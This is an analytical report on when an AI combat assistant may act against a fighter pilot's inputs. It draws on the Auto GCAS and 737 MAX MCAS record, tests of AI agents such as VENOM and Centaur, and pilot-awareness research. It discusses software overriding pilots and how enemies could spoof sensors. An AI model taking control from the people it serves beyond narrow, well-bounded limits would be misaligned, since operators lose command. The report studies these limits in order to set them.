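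The guarantee depends on how accurately the monitor models the aircraft. If damage or an unusual load makes an F-16 pull up more slowly than predicted, the monitor will act too late. It also needs correct sensor data, and it protects only against dangers its designers specified as limits. Hobbs and colleagues accept that run-time assurance still requires some confidence in the controller itself.

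### Auto GCAS and the original MCAS compared

The five questions from the start of the report show how differently the two systems treat the pilot:

| Question | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first delivered |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A predicted recovery path that meets the terrain and its buffer, if supporting subsystems are healthy | A high reading from one angle-of-attack vane, with the flaps up and a pilot flying by hand |
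| How much authority does it have? | Full control for a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up | Up to 2.5 degrees of nose-down stabilizer per command |
| Can it repeat? | Only if it predicts another collision | Yes, five seconds after the pilot stops trimming, with no cap on the total |
| How does the pilot override it? | By interrupting the recovery, or by turning the system off | With the trim switches for a few seconds, or with cutout switches that also disable electric trim |
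| What is the pilot shown? | A notice when it starts and stops, symbols on the head-up display, and training beforehand | No specific indication, and no description in the Lion Air pilots' manuals |

Auto GCAS has far more authority than MCAS had. It takes over the whole aircraft and pulls twice the load that an airliner's pilot may use, yet pilots came to trust it. The main problem with MCAS was therefore not how much authority it had. Auto GCAS acts for a few seconds, for a purpose the pilot understands, and then stops, whereas MCAS could keep acting for as long as a faulty vane gave a high reading.

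If an undetected error triggers Auto GCAS, the aircraft climbs, whereas an error that triggered MCAS made the aircraft descend. An unneeded climb is usually harmless, although it could cause a collision with another aircraft in formation or expose a low-flying fighter to enemy radar.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MCAS, because the Auto GCAS column mostly lists requirements, while the MCAS column lists what investigators found after two crashes. Boeing's assumptions about MCAS also looked reasonable on paper. Auto GCAS has an easier task too. Fighter pilots almost never intend to hit the ground, so the computer rarely has to guess what the pilot wants.

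## When a combat AI assistant may act against the pilot's inputs

AI agents already fly crewed fighters in tests, but in the published trials the pilot hands over control and can take it back. An assistant that acted against the pilot's inputs would take control without being given it. The record of Auto GCAS, MCAS and Airbus's hard limits suggests allowing this only when the aircraft faces a physical danger, such as hitting the ground, that the pilot will not avoid in time. The assistant should not overrule the pilot's tactics or start a weapon release. These conclusions are inferences from other systems, because the published accounts of the trials describe no agent that overrules its pilot.

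### What AI does in crewed fighters now

In June 2026 the US Air Force began flying F-16s modified under the VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) programme. In July an AI agent, software that chooses the manoeuvres itself, controlled one in flight, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. A test pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent. The modification lets the agent move the control surfaces and change the thrust, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*.

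The pilot flips a switch to change between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026), the Pentagon research agency that runs VENOM with the Air Force. DARPA does not say whether moving the stick also returns control to the pilot. The kit left the F-16's core software unchanged, so the agent's commands may still pass through the aircraft's usual limits, though DARPA does not confirm this.

In May and June 2025, Sweden's Saab made three test flights of a Gripen E with Centaur, an AI agent built by the German company Helsing. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes the third, in which Centaur manoeuvred against a crewed Gripen D at beyond visual range and cued the Gripen E's pilot to fire simulated weapons. In some scenarios, the testers cut off data from the command network to see how well the agent performed without it. Nordic Defence Sector's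 *Saab och Helsing genomför testflygning med AI* reports that a safety pilot in the AI-controlled aircraft was ready to take over.

Saab has since flown its own agents on the Gripen E, also in beyond-visual-range scenarios, as Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026. The agents had trained for millions of simulated flight hours. Halldale, which publishes training-industry news, does not describe how the pilot takes back control.

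Less is public about France's Rafale. On 22 September 2026, its manufacturer Dassault announced flight tests of two algorithms to support the crew, one developed in-house and one with Thales/cortAIx. Satam (2026), in *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support*, notes that Dassault disclosed neither what the algorithms do nor how it set up the tests. The company calls the algorithms "controlled and supervised AI", which leaves open whether they affect the flight controls. Elsewhere, Dassault predicts that AI will free crews from flying the aircraft, but that the aircraft will "remain under human control".

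VENOM's agent has far more authority than MCAS had. The switch limits conflict between the pilot and the agent because they take turns flying. But an unconscious pilot can't use the switch, and it doesn't determine what the software should do if it detects a danger while the pilot is flying.

### What US and UK policy requires

The main US policy on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, but does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

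The directive therefore applies directly to an assistant that could fire a missile, and much less to one that could pull a fighter out of a dive. The boundary is debatable, because if software that flies an armed fighter counts as part of a weapon system, the testing requirements would cover dive recovery too.

This policy may be changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a quotation from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing or weakened human judgement over force. The deadline passed in early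 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the revision.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum says that commanders remain accountable. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to go further and write human judgement into law, with a draft defence bill that would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

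Britain's policy covers military AI more broadly. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets out five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Burges Salmon's *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, another law firm's summary, adds that the ministry must keep monitoring each AI system and ensure it works reliably in the conditions it was designed for.

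*Human-In-The-Loop (HITL)*, from the British AI security laboratory LASR, links this policy to the idea that human operators should be able to supervise and override AI. An assistant that overrides its pilot seems to reverse that relationship. It could still fit the policy if the pilot could stop the intervention, although that is an interpretation. The general principles in both countries do not settle when software may oppose a pilot's stick inputs.

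### Research on choosing between pilot and software

A designer could settle every conflict in advance by always giving priority to the pilot, or always to the software. Curran, Kennings and Shin, in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, argue that both choices fail. The three University of Michigan computer scientists treat the original MCAS as giving priority to the software and the revised one as giving it to the pilot. They found little earlier research on such conflicts, so they designed an alternative, SA-MCAS, which works like this:

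1. It estimates the angle of attack in two ways, one from the aircraft's motion through the air and the other from a model of its lift.
2. It keeps the estimates only if they agree.
3. It compares each vane with them and discards any vane that is too far off.
4. If the remaining data show a stall, it trims nose-down, more than once if necessary. If no data remain, it does nothing.

The researchers compared the three versions in an open-source flight simulator with a scripted pilot. In some runs they gave one vane a false reading that jumped, drifted or was wrong by a constant amount. In others, the scripted pilot raised the nose steeply until the aircraft stalled. They then searched for the point at which the aircraft could no longer recover:

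| Test | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest pilot delay the aircraft survived after a false vane reading | 2.8 s | No failures | No failures |
| Steepest pull-up it survived | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
| Longest pilot delay it survived after a stall from a 50° pull-up | 5.6 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |

In the simulator, Boeing's revised MCAS removed the failures caused by a single faulty vane but gave a pilot who had stalled the aircraft 1.7 seconds less to react. Curran and colleagues attribute the lost time to the rule that MCAS may act only once. In every test, SA-MCAS did as well as whichever of Boeing's two versions did better.

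The sensor results are more convincing than the stall results. An airline pilot has almost no reason to raise the nose to 50 degrees, and MCAS was never meant to rescue an aircraft from that. The scripted pilot also retrimmed with the hand wheel, but real pilots normally use electric switches. Curran and colleagues had to rebuild Boeing's software from public descriptions. They also wrongly state that the original MCAS had no cutoff switch.

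SA-MCAS also does not weigh the pilot's judgement against the software's, because its algorithm does not take the pilot's commands as input. The software gets priority if its data pass the check, and otherwise the pilot does. This rule is sensible for a stall, because good data can show that the wing is close to one. But checking the vanes cannot show whether a fighter pilot has a good reason to fly that close to a stall.

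### Six conditions and their counterexamples

The accidents and tests described so far suggest six conditions for letting an assistant start a manoeuvre against the pilot's inputs:

1. The danger is physical and measurable.
2. Independent sensors agree that it exists.
3. The pilot has too little time to respond or is incapacitated.
4. The intervention has bounded authority in total, however often it acts.
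5. It does not repeat against a pilot who has opposed it.
6. An ordinary control movement stops it.

These conditions are inferences, and each has a counterexample. They also do not cover limits that only cap a command, such as the F-16's 9 g limit. Such limits restrict alert pilots all the time, and the F-16's safety record suggests that this can be worthwhile.

A computer can calculate whether a dive will end in the ground, but not whether a pilot's tactics are wise. Even measurements of physical quantities can be wrong. The Qantas A330 pitched down because its flight computers used incorrect angle-of-attack data.

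Requiring sensors to agree would have stopped the original MCAS, but not the envelope protection on the Lufthansa A321, whose two frozen vanes agreed. If each vane gives a false reading on one flight in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both vanes fail together on one flight in 100 million. But if one failure in every hundred has a shared cause such as ice, both fail together on about one flight in a million. Sensors are independent only if they work in different ways. The calculated angle of attack in SA-MCAS comes closer to independence than another vane would.

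An assistant should also check whether the pilot has already begun the right recovery, because lack of time alone does not justify acting against the pilot. The captain who landed on the Hudson River had only seconds left, but he was already raising the nose when the flight-envelope protection weakened his command. Auto GCAS makes this check indirectly. If the pilot pulls up in time, the predicted path changes and the system does not activate.

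MCAS shows why a protection's total authority needs a limit. Auto GCAS, by contrast, takes full control but is limited to one brief manoeuvre. Too tight a limit can also make a protection useless, which is roughly what Curran and colleagues found when MCAS could act only once.

The ban on repeated interventions has the most serious counterexample. The captain of Lion Air 610 correctly opposed MCAS over and over, but the crew of Air France 447 mistakenly kept pulling the nose up into a stall, and software that gave way after the first pull would have let them. A possible compromise is to let the assistant act again only if the danger is new or a sensor it has not yet used confirms the original danger. Some pilots would still fight a correct recovery and die. That risk seems worth accepting, because software that keeps overruling an alert pilot on the same bad data can crash an aircraft that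 has nothing else wrong with it.

A pilot should be able to stop the intervention with an ordinary control movement, because frightened pilots pull on the controls. On the 737 MAX, pulling back did not stop MCAS. But an unconscious pilot may slump onto the stick, and that pressure should not cancel the recovery. The software could ignore light, steady pressure and respond only to a firm movement. Designers would have to test this with pilots at high g, when even a conscious pilot's arm is very heavy.

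### How sure the software has to be

Sensors and predictions are never certain, so the software needs a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability of danger, meaning the chance that the aircraft will be lost unless the software acts. Let $L_m$ be the cost of a missed intervention and $L_f$ the cost of a wrong one. If the software waits, the expected cost is $p\,L_m$. If it acts, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,L_f$. Acting is better when

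$$p > \frac{L_f}{L_f + L_m}$$

If a wrong intervention does a tenth as much harm as a missed one, the threshold for intervening is 1/11, or about 9%. If the two are equally deadly, the threshold is 50%. The formula comes from ordinary decision theory and assumes that a correct intervention always works. The harm ratios are illustrative because no source gives real ones for combat aircraft.

$p$ also depends on the pilot. Suppose the aircraft has a 90% chance of hitting the ground if nobody acts, but an alert pilot would pull up in time in 19 cases out of 20. Then $p$ is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%, and the software should wait. If the pilot is unconscious, $p$ is 90%. It also rises for an alert pilot as the time left to respond runs out, which is why the condition about time matters.

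The pilot's reaction is evidence too. Suppose the software acts when $p$ is 90%, and the pilot pulls against it. If pilots oppose nine in ten wrong interventions but only one in ten correct ones, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 50\%$$

This is still above a 9% threshold, but no longer above a 50% threshold. Software that ignores the pilot's opposition discards some of its best information, although opposition from a disoriented pilot is much less informative.

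At a threshold of exactly 9%, ten interventions would be wrong for every correct one. Pilots would probably turn such a system off, as the pilot who commented on Auto GCAS during its development predicted. $L_f$ therefore has to include aircraft lost later because someone has disabled the system, which raises the threshold, perhaps a lot.

The formula also needs calibrated probabilities. When a learned model gives a 90% chance of danger, the danger should be real in about nine out of ten such cases. A model trained in simulation may be well calibrated there but badly calibrated in combat. Testers on a range can check the height needed for a pull-up far more reliably than they can check a model's estimate of what an enemy pilot will do.

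### An unconscious pilot in a dive

The case for acting is clearest when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot cannot respond. The danger can be measured, and a needless climb usually does far less harm than a crash. Auto GCAS already intervenes in this situation, as it did over Arizona in 2016.

An AI assistant might use a camera or a pulse sensor to detect that the pilot has passed out, which would let it recover the aircraft earlier. That would give more margin, but the assistant might mistake a pilot straining against high g for an unconscious one. Auto GCAS works without determining why nobody is pulling up. It seems better to keep its simple trigger for taking control and use the extra sensors to warn the pilot or call another aircraft.

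### A pilot who exceeds the g limit to evade a missile

Suppose a fighter has a limit of 9 g and its pilot demands 10.5 g to evade a missile. On invented but plausible numbers, the harder turn cuts the chance of a hit from 30% to 20%. It also adds a 5% chance of losing the aircraft, because the structure may fail or the pilot may pass out. If the missile is certainly real, the pilot gains about five percentage points by exceeding the limit. If the missile is real with probability $m$, the harder turn is worth it only when

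$$0.10\,m > 0.05$$

which means that $m$ has to exceed 50%.

To do this calculation, an assistant would have to track the missile as well as the load on the wing, and even then the pilot may have seen something its sensors missed. The pilot is also conscious and acting on purpose. The assistant should therefore make the stick heavier at 9 g but let the pilot deliberately pull past that limit, as the soft limits on a Boeing 777 do.

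This argument does not extend to every limit. An F-16 that exceeds its angle-of-attack limit may go out of control, and an aircraft that cannot manoeuvre is an easy target, so that limit should stay hard. The F-16 and MiG-29 records concern loss of control, so they do not show whether hard or soft g limits save more pilots from missiles.

### An assistant that calculates a different evasive turn

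Suppose the pilot breaks right to avoid a missile, but the assistant calculates that left is better. A wrong turn can be as deadly as no turn, so the 50% threshold applies. In 100 such engagements, say either turn would work in 45, neither would work in 30, only the assistant's would work in 15, and only the pilot's would work in 10. The choice matters only in those last 25, and the assistant is right in 15 of them, or 60%.

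That is above the threshold, but reversing the turn takes time. An F-16 rolling at its top rate of 300 degrees per second needs 0.6 seconds to roll through 180 degrees, and a missile closing at 3,000 feet per second covers 1,800 feet in that time. The aircraft must also reduce g and build it up again, possibly while the pilot pulls the other way. If reversing the turn loses just six of the 60 engagements that the assistant's turn would have won, the pilot's original turn was the better choice.

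AI agents may soon have a much bigger advantage than in this example. Marcus Wandt, Saab's innovation chief and a test pilot, told TWZ that some pilots would still have a chance against an AI-supported opponent, "but that will change fast". If so, the pilot has good reason to let the agent fly the whole engagement, as on the VENOM and Gripen flights. This would provide most of the agent's advantage without the pilot and agent making conflicting inputs halfway through a turn. An assistant that is not already flying should show or speak its recommended turn early enough for the pilot to use it, but should not move the controls itself.

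### Blocking or starting a weapon release

On the Gripen flights in 2025, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and "cued the pilot to fire" (Saab, 2025). An assistant that fired against the pilot's decision would override a judgement about force that a human had already made. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's directive, even though the directive does not require a person to press a button for every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon's categories include both operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

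The six conditions all support the same conclusion, that the assistant should never start a weapon release the pilot has not authorised. Deciding whether a target is hostile is partly a judgement about people's intentions, which no sensor measures directly, and no control movement can call back a bomb once it is released.

Blocking a release is different, because the pilot can usually still fire a second later. Software can reasonably block a bomb release while the landing gear carries the aircraft's weight, for example, because the danger is physical and easy to measure. The landing at Warsaw showed that even this kind of logic can be wrong, so the pilot needs an override.

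The case is harder when the assistant identifies a target as friendly and the pilot thinks it is an enemy. The pilot may die if the assistant is wrong and refuses outright to fire, or may kill an ally if the assistant is right and does nothing. A soft limit fits here too. The assistant could hold the first command, give the reason in a word or two, and release the weapon if the pilot presses again.

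A needless one-second hold does much less harm than a needless refusal. If it does a twentieth as much harm as hitting an ally, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%. But pilots who got 20 false holds for every real one would soon press twice out of habit, so the threshold would have to be higher in practice. When an enemy missile is already on its way, even a second may be too long, so the pilot should be able to turn off the hold before the fight.

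### Slow pilots, false data and fixed priority

One objection is that people are too slow to override anything, as the first Qantas pitch-down showed. A fighter moves even faster. A needless 5 g pull-up from level flight raises the aircraft by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(n-1)\,g\,t^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 32.2 \times 2^2 \approx 260 \text{ feet}$$

in two seconds, enough to hit another aircraft flying just above. An override cannot be the only protection against a wrong intervention. Designers have to make sure that the aircraft survives whatever the software can do before the pilot reacts.

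Software's faster reactions justify overriding the pilot only if the software is right. When MCAS was wrong, it could still trim faster than the pilots could trim back. Speed is a good reason to let the software act in a dive, where waiting for a person means hitting the ground. It is a much weaker reason for a weapon release, because a mistake is permanent and the harm from a short delay usually isn't.

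Enemies may deliberately cause a combat aircraft's systems to fail, a problem airliners rarely face. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* notes that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. Even if random faults occur only once in ten million hours, an enemy can deceive several sensors at once and choose the worst moment to do it. Engineers therefore can't estimate the risk by multiplying small failure probabilities, because that assumes the failures are independent.

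An enemy could send false satellite navigation signals to a fighter flying low through a valley. If the software relies on them, it may wrongly calculate that the aircraft is heading into a mountain and pull up into view of enemy radar. Comparing the signals with the aircraft's own motion sensors and radar altimeter would make the software harder to deceive. If the readings don't match, the software should leave the controls to the pilot. The enemy could then switch off the protection by causing a mismatch, but the pilot would still be able to fly.

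An enemy who could trigger false missile warnings could make an assistant break off an attack, which is another reason not to let it take over for evasive turns. When the Gripen's testers cut off its command data, they tested whether Centaur could work with less information, but an agent that copes with missing data may still act on false data.

Curran and colleagues' objection to fixed priority is right if one rule has to cover everything, but a designer can set priority separately for each task. Software could start a ground-collision recovery if its data pass the checks, and the pilot could interrupt it. The pilot would have priority on tactics and weapons. This design would still have a single point of failure, because a disoriented pilot could cancel a recovery that was needed.

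The alternative is an arbiter that decides during the flight whether to follow the pilot or the software. It might make fewer errors in theory, but a pilot would find it harder to predict who was in control. Curran and colleagues' simulations cannot show how much that matters, because their scripted pilot could react late but could not be confused about who was flying. Curran and colleagues propose hundreds of simulated flight hours with real pilots before anyone puts SA-MCAS in an aircraft. A combat assistant would need at least as many, including some with false data and interventions that the pilots do not expect.

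## What pilots must be told before, during and after an intervention

The first airline crews to fly the 737 MAX had no description of MCAS in their manuals, no training on it and no display that showed when it was acting. After the Lion Air crash, airlines received a written procedure, but an Ethiopian crew whose airline had adopted it crashed four months later. Pilots who fly with a combat AI assistant would therefore need a description of it, practice with false activations, a very short message while it acts, and a record that reaches the next crew.

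### What 737 MAX pilots could not see

Pilots who flew the previous 737 could qualify on the MAX with a computer-based course and no simulator session. The trim wheels beside the thrust levers turned when MCAS acted, but they also turn when the autopilot, the speed trim function or the pilot moves the stabilizer. A crew watching the wheels could tell that the stabilizer was moving, but not what was moving it or why.

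The AOA DISAGREE alert, which appears when the two angle-of-attack vanes give different readings, was missing for another reason. According to the FAA, Boeing meant it to be standard on every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 80% of the fleet flew without a working alert. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, planned to fix it in a later software update, and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

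A working alert would have warned pilots that a vane was probably wrong, but a crew that had never heard of MCAS had no reason to connect a faulty vane with a moving stabilizer.

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that a cockpit has to show what the automation is doing both when it fails and when it "performs as designed" but still causes a safety event. MCAS is an example of the second case. Its software responded to a high angle-of-attack reading as Boeing had programmed it to, so a light that reported only software failures would have stayed off.

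### Why Boeing left MCAS out

Boeing reasoned that pilots would not notice MCAS in normal flying and would treat a malfunction like any other runaway stabilizer. It also had a financial motive, because it wanted regulators to accept the MAX without simulator training and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they required it.

The House committee's 2020 report found that Boeing employees worried as early as 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. In March 2016, the month Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the crew manual, and the FAA agreed.

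In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. In a settlement worth over $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about MCAS. The group, which sets training requirements, left MCAS out of its report on the MAX, so the airlines' manuals and training left it out too.

A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the low-speed change. The case against Boeing never went to trial, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the department's request. The settlement is good evidence of what the FAA's training group did not know, but the acquittal makes it harder to say who inside Boeing was responsible.

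An air force could have a similar motive. If a new fighter function requires every pilot to go back to the simulator, both the manufacturer and a commander short of pilots have a reason to describe it as a small change.

### What the 2018 directive told crews

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required a revised runaway stabilizer procedure. It warned that a false reading from one vane could cause repeated nose-down trim and listed the signs, such as a stick shaker on one side only. It told crews to control the aircraft with the column and electric trim, then to use the cutout switches if the stabilizer kept moving.

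A Boeing bulletin from the day before added that each movement could last up to ten seconds and might start again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switches. Neither document used the name MCAS. Boeing named and described the function in a message to airlines on 10 November.

Pilots now had most of the facts they needed to survive a false activation, but they had to use them in the right order. The procedure listed moving the cutout switches as a step, but the advice to trim the aircraft back before cutting power to the electric trim was only in a note, which a frightened crew is likely to forget while following the steps.

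### Was the information enough?

The directive probably helped the Ethiopian crew identify the right switches, which the Lion Air 610 crew never did. But the Ethiopian crew used the switches before trimming the aircraft back, and then could not correct the trim with the hand wheel.

The FAA had let the MAX keep flying partly because one Lion Air flight had landed safely, which it took as evidence that an average crew could cope. Yet only two crews without prior knowledge of MCAS had faced the fault by then, and one had crashed. If we treat them as a random sample, one success in two attempts is compatible with any true success rate from about 1% to 99%. The crew that succeeded also had help from a third pilot.

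In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The estimate assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly. Under that assumption, the next crew to face the fault had a 1% chance of failing, compared with 50% if only half of all crews could cope. One crash cannot establish the true rate, but it is strong evidence that 99% was too optimistic.

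It is easy to be too hard on the MAX crews, who were criticized for poorly applying the runaway trim checklist, whose steps pilots are supposed to know by heart. Van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) discuss the checklist and this criticism, and warn that even people who know about hindsight bias have to work to understand why a crew acted as it did. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked whether training prepares pilots for failures they have never met, "not even in training", and a written procedure does not solve that problem.

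### The changes of 2020

The FAA required the AOA DISAGREE alert to work on every MAX. The caution light that comes on when the new software turns MCAS off is labelled SPEED TRIM FAIL because MCAS is part of the speed trim system. Neither alert indicates that MCAS is acting. The crew still has to notice the trim wheel turning, which is acceptable only because the new software keeps the trim movement small enough for the pilot to counter with the column.

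Boeing also revised or added eight procedures for abnormal situations, including runaway stabilizer, unreliable airspeed and disagreement between the angle-of-attack vanes. The new runaway stabilizer checklist has a separate step for relieving the column force with electric trim before using the cutout switches.

Simulator training became compulsory. Pilots must see MCAS activate correctly near a stall, use the hand wheel to deal with a runaway stabilizer, and handle a falsely high reading from an angle-of-attack vane during take-off. The last exercise recreates the confusing warnings of the accident flights.

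Endsley, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) who testified to the House committee, noted that the NTSB and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had both cited neglect of the field. The 2020 changes deal with that neglect for one function on one aircraft. A combat assistant would have many functions, and its designers would have to decide what the pilot needs to know about each.

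### What research says about surprised pilots

An "automation surprise" occurs when an automatic system does something its crew did not expect. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, wrote in 1989 that pilots need to be able to tell what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Later researchers added that pilots also need to know why it did something and how to make it stop. They call a system "observable" if the cockpit lets pilots find out such things easily.

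Pilots often can't explain why automation behaved unexpectedly. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, 202 airline pilots tried to explain five such events. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event. If two pilots each have an independent 19% chance of understanding an event, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them will. A pilot alone in a fighter has only the 19% chance. The pilots in the study weren't fighting the controls while they explained the events, so results in a real emergency could well be worse.

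The wide range suggests that system design matters as much as pilot skill, because pilots who were merely careless would probably have done about equally badly on all five events.

*Models of Automation surprise* used a field study to compare two theories of how surprises arise. One attributes them to what an individual pilot knows and notices. The other treats a surprise as something people work out gradually, using the cockpit and each other. The data fitted the second theory well. A longer manual therefore seems a weak remedy by itself, because pilots also need cues during the event to help them correct a wrong first idea.

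McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a neural-network aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and its pilots were more likely to try a different response when their first did not work.

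An assistant's overall accuracy can lead a pilot to trust it too little or too much. Suppose an assistant is right 99% of the time in four situations out of five, and 54% of the time in the fifth. It is right 90% of the time overall. A pilot who knows only the 90% figure will trust the assistant too little in the first four situations and far too much in the fifth.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes an experiment in conditions closer to those of a future fighter cockpit. Participants flew live combat manoeuvres in which an AI agent appeared to control the aircraft while they worked on other combat tasks. The researchers measured participants' gaze, workload, performance and trust in the agent. A system that helped participants divide their attention between the agent and the other tasks raised performance and trust, and lowered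 workload.

The improvement in performance is encouraging, but the increase in trust is harder to judge, because more trust is better only if it is warranted, and this agent was simulated.

### Before the flight

The following requirements are inferences from this research and the accidents, not an existing military standard. First, the manual should describe every function that can move the controls without a command from the pilot, however rarely it acts. Boeing left MCAS out of the manual because pilots were not supposed to notice it, but pilots can't learn from experience about a function they rarely notice.

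The description can be short enough for a pilot to memorise. For a ground-collision recovery, it might read: "The system rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g when the predicted path meets the ground. It acts once per event. A firm stick movement stops it. It does not act with the landing gear down." Another page should explain what the function does when it receives false data, including what the pilot will see and feel.

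Pilots then need to practise. Suppose a false activation happens once in 10,000 flights, and a pilot makes 4,000 flights in a career. The chance of ever meeting one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{4000} \approx 33\%$$

Two pilots in three would never experience an intervention, and most of the others would first experience one in flight. Simulator research also suggests that pilots diagnose autopilot failures better after exploring a system's behaviour with some guidance.

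Instructors should not announce which activations are false, and they should include plenty of correct ones, since a pilot who practises only on false activations may learn to fight every recovery. Pilots should also feel the function work correctly in a real aircraft at a safe height, because a ground-based simulator cannot reproduce a sustained 5 g pull-up.

### During the intervention

A pilot has very little time to take in a message during an intervention. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says five words in two seconds. That is long enough for a voice to say "Recovering, terrain", which tells the pilot that the software is acting and why, but not to explain how the software compared the terrain map with the radar altimeter.

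The notices that Auto GCAS gives at the start and end of a recovery are enough for a single brief manoeuvre. A function that acts for longer, or more than once, should also show how much control the pilot has left. On the hypothetical aircraft described earlier, full elevator offsets ten degrees of stabilizer. If the stabilizer is $\Delta s$ degrees too far nose-down, the share of nose-up elevator that remains is

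$$1 - \frac{\Delta s}{10}$$

This falls to 75% after one uncorrected movement of 2.5 degrees, 50% after the second, 25% after the third, and zero after the fourth. A gauge showing these numbers would warn the pilot that the situation was getting worse even if each movement felt the same. It would also keep working if a vane failed, because it depends on the stabilizer's position, not the angle of attack.

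A gauge and a voice also give the pilot more to take in. Chen (2026) lists ways pressure can impair pilots in abnormal events, including fixating on one thing, making hasty decisions and losing track of the automation's mode. Startle and surprise can make these worse. When the assistant intervenes, the cockpit should therefore hold back messages that can wait and make the message about the intervention the most prominent.

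Fighter pilots may also have more to watch in future. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) describes a prototype helmet display from BAE Systems, which expects pilots to direct swarms of drones as well as fly. BAE has an interest in that forecast because it sells the equipment, but the F-16 and Gripen trials suggest the same. A helmet display keeps a message in view wherever the pilot looks, but it can also clutter the view.

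Pilots can feel a cue through the stick without having to read or listen to anything. The active stick that Altunkaya and colleagues connected to their simulated F-16 could receive new commands up to 200 times a second, so a cue could start almost as soon as the software acted. The stick's shaker also had adjustable strength and frequency, so designers could make an intervention feel different from a stall warning.

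But pilots can't learn much from force alone. A stick that pushes back could mean that the wing is near a stall, that the load is too high or that the assistant is flying. Pilots of the 777 already have this problem when the column feels heavy. It would be safer to use force to signal that the assistant is acting, and a word or symbol to show why. Designers would have to compare these combinations in tests with pilots at high g, when both feeling and vision get worse.

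### What a learned model can truthfully explain

A simple monitor can report the true reason for its intervention because that reason is the rule that triggered it. If it intervenes when the predicted path meets the terrain, "terrain" is an accurate explanation, even if the terrain map is wrong.

A neural network that chooses a turn has no such rule. Its output depends on very many learned weights. Engineers could train another model to explain the choice in a fluent sentence, but that explanation might not match the calculation. The pilot might be told "Turning left to avoid the missile" when the decision really depended on the position of a different aircraft. In a cockpit, a plausible but false reason can be worse than none because it may stop the pilot from looking further.

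The software can still truthfully show the missile track it received, how old the data are, the turn it recommends, and how often that version was right in similar tests. None of this is presented as the network's reasoning. A pilot who sees that the missile track is eight seconds old has a good reason to ignore the advice.

*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its author, Major Greg Search, was the first US Air Force pilot to operate one of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. He argues that testers can measure an agent's tendencies because its behaviour, which may look random, comes from a trained model. He wants simulators to produce a "heatmap" of the agent's reliability at each task, and wants operators to consider whether sensor data in combat will be as good as in training.

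Search also argues that operators should expect surprises and judge them on their merits, because the agent's purpose is to find solutions that people did not anticipate. In his view, no current guidance teaches operators to tell whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". During an early test flight, an agent that was supposed to stay inside a defined area made an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded it to fly a preplanned heading.

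That advice suits a distant uncrewed aircraft, which the operator can watch and redirect, but not an assistant that takes the controls from a pilot 300 feet above a hillside. A pilot with two seconds can't judge whether a surprising manoeuvre is a good one. Interventions against the pilot should therefore always use manoeuvres the pilot knows, and the assistant should improvise only in tasks the pilot has handed over.

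### After the flight

The Lion Air captain's report about the trim reached his airline's safety department but did not reach the next crew before takeoff. After every intervention, a combat aircraft should automatically save the sensor readings, the software's command, the pilot's inputs and the software version, so that the record does not depend on a tired pilot's description.

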